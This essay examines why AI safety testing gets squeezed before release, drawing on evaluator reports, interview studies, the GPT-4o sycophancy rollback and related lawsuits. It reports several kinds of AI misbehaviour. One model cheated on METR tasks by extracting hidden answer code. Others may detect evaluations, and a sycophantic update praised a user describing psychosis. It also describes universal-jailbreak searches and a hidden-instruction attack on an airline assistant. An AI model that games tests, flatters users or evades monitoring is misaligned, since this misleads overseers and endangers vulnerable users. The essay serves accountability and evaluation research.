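Longer testing windows also cost the developer money and take up its employees' attention. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that employees have to oversee the evaluators and that the release may have to wait. They think standard terms and a single contact person would reduce the burden. They also suggest that evaluators may need less deep access for a minor update than for a much more capable model, and it seems sensible to vary testing time in the same way.

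### What testers cannot do in a week

Charnock and colleagues say that testers who get one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and reuse attacks that worked before, but they usually lack time to design a new test, adapt an old one, repeat failed runs, or build software that helps the model use tools and work through a long task. If the model then scores low on a test of dangerous abilities, it may lack those abilities, or the testers may have failed to bring them out. More time also reduces false alarms, because testers can check a surprising result before reporting it.

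Hiring more testers speeds up only the work that people can do in parallel. For example, OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a well-protected web browser, and it succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that the browser Astra had been given lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. Testers could run a hundred such attempts at once, but they could not start the corrected run until someone had noticed the mistake. One error like this could use up most of a three-day testing window.

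METR had a different problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

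METR might have got a usable figure by fixing the tasks and running them again, though it did not blame a lack of time. It still concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. If an evaluator's own test fails and it has no time to run another, it has to rely more on the company it is checking.

### Apollo's decision not to assess Claude Opus 4.6

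Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026 and another on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, February 5. Even if Apollo had tested until the day before the release, it would have had only eight working days, and it has indicated that it had less time than that. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time.

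Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests, but Apollo had already raised the question of whether this was because the model was honest or because it detected that it was being tested. Repeating the same test would not settle this, because the model could recognize it every time. Testers need experiments that separate the two explanations, and these take time to design and debug.

Declining was probably more useful to the public than a rushed result. If Apollo had reported finding no serious deception, many readers would have been reassured despite any caveats. An evaluator can warn the public that it needs more time, but the developer can still keep to its schedule, and Apollo's decision did not stop the release.

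### Can automation and experience replace time?

OpenAI's point about automation is partly right. Before it released GPT-5.6, it used software to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with many different forbidden requests. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip, which 10,000 chips could finish in about three days. OpenAI reports that the best attack it found succeeded on 10% of cybersecurity tasks at first and on none after the company strengthened its safeguards.

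Testers also need less time when they have worked with a developer's earlier models. The private teams that attacked GPT-5.6 had worked with OpenAI on several earlier launches, so they already knew how its safeguards worked. METR could judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in two weeks largely because it had recently tested GPT-5. METR found no change in the newer model's design, training incentives or access to tools that would greatly alter the risk. Two weeks may be enough when a new model is a small step from one that testers know well.

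But the UK institute's results on GPT-5.6 are strong evidence against relying on automation and experience alone. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, even though OpenAI's software and the private teams were looking for the same kind of weakness. OpenAI worked to fix each one the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more like them if it kept testing.

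A few hours can therefore be enough to find a failure, but not to show that the developer has fixed it. The developer needs time to change the safeguards, and testers need time to attack the new version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final configuration. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards and that other outside red teamers had confirmed the fix.

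Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Automation can run such a test quickly, but someone has to notice that the old one no longer works and write a replacement.

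Testing is also getting harder. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. For example, a test of several AI agents working together has many more sources of variation than a test of one chatbot. This suggests that testing periods should be getting longer for the most capable systems, even if automation shortens routine checks.

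OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections against misuse and unauthorized actions. Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity, so the delay may be weak evidence of how OpenAI treats ordinary releases.

### Testing a version that nobody will use

Evaluators who start early have more time to test, but the developer may still be changing the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that after 20 business days the version under test may differ too much from the one the public gets. This was part of the 2025 dispute over OpenAI's testing, in which a former technical employee criticized the company for testing versions it was still developing. OpenAI answered that those versions were nearly identical to the final models.

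Even in a short testing window, evaluators may get an earlier version than the one released. METR had seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5. But if evaluators test only the final version, any serious finding threatens the release date. A developer could give evaluators an early version for most of the window and keep the last week for repeating the most important tests on the final one. It can at least state which version each result describes, which McCaslin and colleagues include in their standard.

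A rule that sets a minimum testing time must specify which version of the model the time is counted from. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers the first version, the final version, or any version similar enough to the final one. Under the proposal, a developer would have to wait before using a new model internally, perhaps 10 calendar days at first and up to 90 later. The wait for a version would start when the developer gave an auditor its hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact contents. Changing the model would change the hash, so nobody could pass off an old test as a test of the new version. But a late safety fix would also start a new wait, which could tempt a developer to leave a small flaw unfixed. The auditor could make exceptions for emergencies, but not for routine fixes.

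Continuous access for outside evaluators would make the starting date matter less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program that followed in November 2026 appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some questions cannot be answered by spending more time with a finished model. For example, METR wants to know whether training is making models better behaved or only better at hiding their actions from the company's monitoring. It says a traditional test before release cannot answer this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

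## Why does testing come at the end of development?

Competition makes companies hurry, but they could save time on design or programming instead of testing. They usually shorten testing because it comes last. There are good practical reasons for this order, but deadlines and pay are also major reasons for it.

### Some tests need a finished system

The hidden-instruction attack on the airline's assistant works only once the assistant can read the inbox and open the booking records. A tester could try the attack earlier on a mock-up with invented bookings, but would have to repeat the test on the finished product, just as evaluators who test an early version of a model have to test the final version again.

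The available tools are also better suited to late testing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. It finds that tools for measuring bias mostly score a model's outputs, and few help a team examine its data or early design choices.

Testers who want to start early may also lack access. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of them worked with product teams that did not give testers the same connection to the system that customers would get, so the only effective way to test it was to write scripts that collected its answers. Outsiders have even less access, since executives are often reluctant to show them experimental features.

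These are good reasons to test the finished system, but not to leave all review until then, since a team can review a design before building it.

### The launch date comes first

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a scientist who joined the ethics work on a major product and learned that it would ship in three months. "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," the scientist was told. "Do your best." This happened even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

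Launch dates often have little to do with how long testing takes. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, whose job is to find and reduce harm from their company's AI products. According to these interviews, senior managers set launch dates to beat investors' expectations with frequent new products.

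Once the release date is fixed, delays in earlier work reduce the time for testing. Suppose a team plans ten weeks of building and two weeks of testing. If building takes 10% longer than planned, testing loses one of its two weeks. If building takes 20% longer, no time is left for testing. In general, if the plan allows *b* weeks for building and *t* weeks for testing, and building runs over by a fraction *x*, testing loses a fraction *xb*/*t* of its time. Designers who finish late can pass the delay on to programmers, and programmers can pass it on to testers, but no later stage before release can absorb the testers' delay.

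These interview studies describe testers who are short of time, but none measured how often this happens. Deng and colleagues found that people who check for bias or privacy problems often have to work within timetables and budgets set by product teams, so some manage only superficial checks. Start-ups have more trouble than large companies because they are fighting to survive and rarely have a dedicated team. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, also linked competitive pressure to shorter timelines for governance.

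Testers can also start late because nobody told them about the project. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that release dates were sometimes secret even from staff trying to plan ethics work around them. Many ethics staff therefore rely on personal contacts to learn what product teams are building. Frequent reorganizations disrupt these contacts. One intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months.

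### Companies reward launches

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. One of them said that companies reward employees for bringing in revenue, launching products and getting people to use them more. Someone who finds a good reason to delay a launch isn't rewarded for it, and may cause colleagues to miss their targets.

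Ali and colleagues found that promotions could depend on meeting launch deadlines and improving the company's main measures of success. A former engineer told them that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of another team's launch. Another interviewee said nobody had opposed her suggestions, but product teams felt they had no time for them before the launch.

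In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven of the interviewees worked on responsible AI as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were already on their way to release.

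Product teams also plan over shorter periods than ethics staff. Ahlawat and colleagues report that product goals typically cover two weeks to three months. A product team is likely to keep postponing ethics work that takes longer than that, such as building a new dataset, unless the work is one of its own goals.

### A study of red teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, studied the timing of red teaming more directly. They interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or worked closely with those who did, using the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the 15 people in the main study, six worked on AI risks inside technology companies, two worked for independent red-teaming firms, two worked on government projects and five were university researchers. The interviewees' projects included a social media bot, an educational product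 for schoolchildren and a therapy assistant.

In 11 cases, red teaming began after developers had built the software, and in the other four it began just before public release. The company behind the therapy assistant consulted psychologists while the product was still a mock-up, but for advice rather than red teaming.

These numbers don't measure how common late red teaming is in China, let alone elsewhere. The researchers recruited people online and then asked them to suggest others, so some may have known each other and had similar experiences. More than half of the participants had done red teaming for less than a year, and may never have followed a product from design to release. The university researchers may also have known less about company schedules than the people who had to meet them.

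The red teamers often had little standing in their organizations. On one government project, six junior testers faced a "blue team" of seventeen senior engineers, whose job was to defend the system. On another project, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Testers in that position probably cannot demand an earlier start or insist on a finding that their seniors dislike.

Some organizations also tested mainly to satisfy regulators. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. This kind of testing requires only a working system and a list, so organizations have little reason to begin it during design.

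An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be the "second least" compliant. Safety violations were common in the industry, the engineer said, regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and being the safest would make the product worse for customers. The engineer had no obvious reason to invent such an unflattering account, but one person's account is not enough to establish what the rest of the industry does.

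### Why does a late finding meet resistance?

Testers who arrive after the product is built can still ask for small repairs, such as an extra filter or a new line in the model's instructions, but design flaws are harder to fix. If a hidden instruction can make the airline's assistant forward bookings, the most reliable repair may be to stop it from sending any email without an employee's approval. The team could decide this in a meeting during design, but just before launch they would have to rebuild part of the product and test it again, which would delay the release.

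In one case that Ren and colleagues describe, red teamers attacked weather-prediction software. They generated entertaining reports of invented weather disasters, which managers thought might be useful for promotion on social media. The red teamers also got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. This exposed a flaw in the system's basic design that the defenders could not repair. The managers were furious, ordered the attacks to stop and wanted the defenders to win.

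In another case, a manager hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In both cases only the testers' side is known, and a manager may have other reasons to stop an attack, such as disruption to colleagues' work. But both accounts fit what one would expect when a finding threatens a schedule.

Ren and colleagues attribute this resistance partly to the money a company has already spent on development. That money is gone whatever the company decides, so it is a poor reason to ignore a flaw. The expense and delay of rebuilding the product are a better reason, and they fall on managers who may have promised their superiors or a client a launch date.

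Product teams often respond to a problem found late with a quick fix that leaves the cause in place. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues about a company that introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, which broke its other systems. Another expected product teams to choose such fixes nine times out of ten when no responsible AI specialists were involved.

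Late testing can also change what testers recommend. One participant in the same study found that product teams nearly always thought about ethics at the end of development. They therefore learned to focus on fixes that were still possible then, and to spend less time recommending bigger ones, such as collecting new data. This is sensible, but if many testers do the same, managers may hear little about problems that would have been worth fixing earlier.

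### Why are ethics findings harder to press than security findings?

A security tester can often prove that a flaw exists by exploiting it, as the red team did when it paused the weather sensors, but an ethics tester often has to argue that a product will harm someone later. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by making it less engaging. He never saw any strong enough to convince the company.

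There is also often no agreed pass mark. When ethics staff recommended tools that measure how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often the ethics staff had no clear answer, and there was none in the law. Generative AI has made this harder, because a chatbot can give so many different responses that people struggle to define a fair one. It is even harder for an airline to decide how well an assistant must respond to a grieving customer before release.

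Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics staff lacked the established practices and measures that security and legal staff can rely on, and had no clear regulations to cite. One research leader said that people would ignore an ethics process if they saw it as an obstacle with no value, because nothing forced them to follow it. Engineers sometimes also judged whether a possible harm was technically realistic, which left them free to dismiss it.

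Legal requirements can change this quickly. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. A product manager said there is virtually no way to get fairness work done if it carries no legal risk in the near future and makes the product much worse by the company's own measures.

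Many ethics staff therefore present their findings as problems of product quality. One told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works well for problems that annoy many customers, such as a chatbot that makes up facts, but less well for harm to a small group. An engineer in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic engagement, but the product team resisted because there was too little of that content for the work to affect the team's main goals.

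None of these studies followed similar security and ethics findings through the same company to see which ones led to changes. Ethics staff may also overestimate how easy their security colleagues have it. Clear proof makes a flaw harder to deny, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a redesign. In the weather case, managers stopped the testing even though the security finding had clear proof.

### Is testing starting earlier?

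In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Early studies mostly found that companies tested for bias after a public incident or because one employee insisted. But research from 2024 and 2025 describes many teams that look for bias in their data, and think about who might be harmed, while they are still deciding what problem the system should solve.

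Some of the companies that Ahlawat and colleagues studied had also made ethics review part of every release, alongside reviews of privacy, security and accessibility. Product teams knew the review was coming, so they had to think about possible harms in advance. Named employees had to approve different stages and could require essential changes before launch.

It is hard to tell how far this trend extends. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. Only nine had participants from Asia, so the trend may not apply to companies like those Ren and colleagues studied. Interviewees may not be typical of their industry either. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

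Testing earlier can also make red teamers less independent. One researcher whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for weaknesses related to that training, which makes their attacks less creative and easier to defend against. A company could avoid this by involving some testers during design and, once the system is finished, bringing in others who have never worked with the developers.

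Some ethics staff think it is reasonable to leave certain problems until after release, because no team can foresee everything and it helps to see how people use a product. This argument applies only to problems that nobody has found yet. Two people who worked on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that their companies had already known about some of the problems that dominated the news after a release, and had chosen not to prioritize them.

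## What happened when testers' doubts were overruled?

Companies rarely admit that they released a product despite their testers' doubts, but OpenAI did so on May 2, 2025. A week earlier, it had released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company had to withdraw it.

### The April 2025 update

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with users or flattery of them).

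*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many versions of the update. OpenAI picked a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and tried them on some users. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

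Experienced staff also did what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by talking to the model, and some said its behavior "felt" slightly off. In OpenAI's description of its process, these sessions come before the user trial, but the newspaper places them after it. Either way, the company had both results when it made its decision.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, included a rule against it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

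The update had good scores, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because trial users had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the answers they reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of such answers could reach many vulnerable people.

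Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, from late March, had a milder form of the same problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI did not want to restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

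### Why did the numbers win?

The user trial was not independent evidence that the update was good, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then measured those ratings, among other things, in the trial. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well in the trial because of its flattery. Choosing the most popular of several versions made it more likely that the chosen version would flatter users.

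Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 out of 1,000 updates are dangerously sycophantic. User trials go well for 90% of the sycophantic updates and 60% of the others, so 90 sycophantic updates and 540 others pass. Whatever the trial results, testers say that something feels off about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. So 54 sycophantic updates and 108 others pass the trial but make testers uneasy. An update in this group has a one in three chance of being sycophantic, compared with one in ten before any testing. In this example, the good trial result should have made managers slightly more worried, because sycophantic updates pass more often than others.

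OpenAI also had reason to doubt that frequent use was a good sign. In 2024, red teamers with early access to ChatGPT's voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. The launch led OpenAI to study its users' emotional well-being with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that fall they followed 981 people for a month. Voice mode made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their heavy use may have been a result of their problems rather than the cause, but a version that brings people back every day is still not necessarily better for them.

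Managers at OpenAI had no rule for weighing a tester's impression against a favorable measurement. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but its review of general behavior was less formal. Without a rule, a tester who objects to a launch has only a feeling to set against the scores a manager can cite in its defense. The newsletter Interconnects similarly wrote that OpenAI could not measure the signal that the model was strange.

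It is easy to judge this decision too harshly in hindsight. Testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens. Interconnects described GPT-4o as far from the first recent release to seem odd. If testers complain about most updates, a complaint about any one of them is weak evidence of a problem.

But a short delay would probably have done little harm. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and had not planned to announce it, so customers were not waiting for it. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that a company should at least find out why a model feels off before launching it. This is a modest demand, since managers could still launch the model once they had an explanation.

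Accounts differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with praise.

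Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but left it out of their test reports. In that case, the people who made the decision received only a vague version of a specific warning. If they did see the specific version, the mistake was mainly one of judgment.

### What could the testers have written?

The testers needed to turn "it feels off" into a checkable claim, such as "the new version endorses bad plans more often than the current one." They could have written 50 messages in which a user proposes something unwise, like stopping medication or putting their savings into a hopeless business, and sent each one to both versions.

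Suppose, for illustration, that the current version endorsed four of the plans and the new one endorsed 19. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. A small team could probably have done the work in a day or two, and managers would have had a number to compare with the trial results.

The warning should also have included two or three of the worst conversations and explained who they could hurt. A manager who sees ChatGPT congratulate a psychotic user can understand the problem without statistics. Most importantly, the testers should have said that the user trial could not settle the question, because flattery improves the ratings.

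Finally, the testers could have asked for something specific, such as a week's delay to retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal, and said what result would satisfy them. Managers might still have refused, but they would have known what risk they were taking.

### What changed afterwards?

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a version before release.

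OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions even when user trials look good, so *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* is a little unfair to complain that the company made no specific commitment not to repeat its mistake. However, OpenAI did not say how strong an impression had to be to block a launch, or who would judge it.

In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises. The company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. A sycophancy score in a system card would show that OpenAI now tests for sycophancy, but readers would also need the pass mark and the name or role of anyone who can waive it to know whether the test can block a launch.

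GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions, and experts who spoke to the New York Times agreed that it was safer. But some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a message to all employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Testers still had to compete with the kind of measurement that OpenAI had put ahead of their doubts in April, though none of this shows that the company went back to ignoring them.

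### The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o's testing had drawn complaints from the start. In a July 2024 Washington Post story, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that some safety staff had felt pressure to rush tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons and cyberattacks, to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The tests took one week, and OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before they began.

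A member of the testing team confirmed that the tests took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said the team had enough time to complete them. In April he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities so testing could start as soon as the model was ready.

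OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had also held back some multimedia features for further safety work and promised more time for future testing.

GPT-4o's launch is a weaker example of an overruled warning than the April 2025 update. Employees complained about the schedule, but they expected the model to pass, and the story doesn't report that anyone found a specific danger that managers ignored. Testing also lasted longer than one week, since outside red teamers had access to the model from early March.

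The fallback plan suggests that leaders had considered what to do if the tests went badly. But the team had to warn the advisory group for such results that it would have little time to review them. A bad result could have changed which version OpenAI released, but a subtle problem would have been easy to miss.

### What do the lawsuits allege?

Later lawsuits make stronger claims about the 2024 launch. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman moved the launch up to May 13, 2024, to come a day before a Google event. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier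 v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the last two claims in another case.

Some of these allegations have more support than others. OpenAI staff confirmed that one set of tests took a week. The Raine complaint cites press reports for its claim that testing was cut from months to a week, but the Washington Post story doesn't give the length of time the tests should have taken. The complaint gives no source alongside its claim that Altman personally overruled anyone.

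Also, Adam Raine died two weeks before the April 2025 update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. More time for the rushed tests might not have helped, since they covered catastrophic dangers, not how ChatGPT treats a person in crisis.

The complaint's argument about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o is better. It cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give self-harm instructions in single-message tests but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The parents' lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages.

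The longer tests may have been harder in other ways. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the lawyers are right, another month of single-message tests would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) does not discuss the claims about rushed testing, but says the original complaint quoted Raine's chats selectively.

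A San Francisco court is handling many of the GPT-4o cases together, and they are still at an early stage. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, another family joined the cases, alleging that GPT-4o had coached their daughter, who had epilepsy, off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the claims as unproven and contested, and notes that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February 2026.

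Eight state attorneys general have sued separately, alleging that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). If OpenAI has to hand over internal messages in any of these cases, the public may learn what testers told its leaders.

### When did test results change a release?

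Anthropic changed its plans for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Early signs in training suggested the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before letting employees use it widely. Employees got access on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

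In April Anthropic gave the model only to a few partners, such as organizations that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. Its safety framework did not require these limits. The company then developed the Fable models, described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to make similar abilities more widely available. It released the first in June, about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

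OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows that a company can respond to test results within days. On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from that week's test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that the model had reached its highest danger level for cybersecurity. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. When it released the model in September, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

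OpenAI had reasons for caution besides the test results. It had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after other AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI staff had also said at a security conference that week that the company was slowing down testing while it improved its security practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

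Astra's testers had two advantages over the people who felt uneasy about GPT-4o. They could show working attacks, and OpenAI had already written down what such results would mean. The written threshold gave managers less to argue about, though it was probably not essential, since Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without one.

The two companies also stood to gain from publicity, because announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release suggests to customers that it is very powerful. A company gets no such benefit from announcing that its chatbot endorses delusions. There is no public evidence that managers at either company wanted a wide release and were overruled. The cases show that test results can change a release, but not that testers can win a dispute with managers who want to launch.

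### How often are warnings overruled?

A handful of known cases isn't enough to answer this, because the public hears about only some warnings. Overruled warnings tend to become public if users notice the harm, employees talk to reporters or the company admits its mistake, and heeded ones if the company wants credit for its caution. If testers persuade a manager to fix a problem quietly, or a company ignores a warning and nothing goes wrong, people outside the company are unlikely to find out.

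If the public knows of two serious warnings that companies overruled and two that they did not, companies could be overruling a fifth of such warnings or four-fifths. Suppose testers give 100 serious warnings and companies overrule 20. The public will know of two of each kind if it hears about 10% of the overruled warnings and 2.5% of the others. It will also know of two of each if companies overrule 80 and it hears about 2.5% of those and 10% of the others.

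Both GPT-4o cases come from OpenAI, which may overrule its testers unusually often. It may also be that its employees talk to reporters more, or that the company was more candid about the April update than its rivals are about theirs. Its account covers only that update, not how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier ones or what happened when they did.

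## Does earlier testing delay a release or speed it up?

Earlier testing takes up a product team's time before anyone knows whether there is a problem. The usual argument for it is that a flaw costs far more to fix late, often "100 times" more. The evidence for that figure is poor, but early testing can save time even if the difference is much smaller.

### Where does "100 times" come from?

In 1976 the software engineer Barry Boehm reported that mistakes cost more to fix later in development. His book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) combined data on large systems from IBM, Bell Labs, TRW and GTE. On large projects, fixing a mistake at the end of development cost up to 100 times as much as fixing it at the start. On small projects the cost rose much less. The increase is plausible, because once programmers have built on a mistaken requirement, correcting one sentence of it can mean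 changing hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests.

For *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that delay makes problems harder to fix and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. Only nine sources, including four in the book, had data from real projects, and the researchers could not get the raw data to check them. One paper listed nine supposed studies showing increases of up to 1,000 times, but four were fictitious examples and only Boehm's book used real project data.

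Many articles credit the figure to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The newsletter Computer Things reports that Laurent Bossavit searched exhaustively for the study and that it does not exist. *Rubric*, an investigation of the same figures, found that the institute was a corporate training program, not a research body.

The other common source is *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), which the Research Triangle Institute prepared for NIST, the US standards agency. It estimated that software errors cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year and that better testing could save $22.5 billion of this, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Software Bugs Cost Billions Annually* (2002). NIST said that over half of all errors were found only late in development or after the product was on sale.

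These totals don't show how the cost of a single repair grows with time. Users also bore more than half of the $59.5 billion, so software companies would probably have received only part of the savings from testing earlier.

### What do newer data show?

Menzies and colleagues also tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers recorded about 47,000 defects and logged their working time by the minute. The table gives the median time per defect, including the time to find the fault and check the repair.

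| Origin of the mistake | Fixed early | Fixed late |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in tests of single units |
| Requirements | 13 minutes, in requirements review | 24 minutes, in tests of the whole system |
| Design | 11 minutes, in design review | 14 minutes, in acceptance tests with users |
| Coding | 10 minutes, in code review | 16 minutes, in acceptance tests with users |

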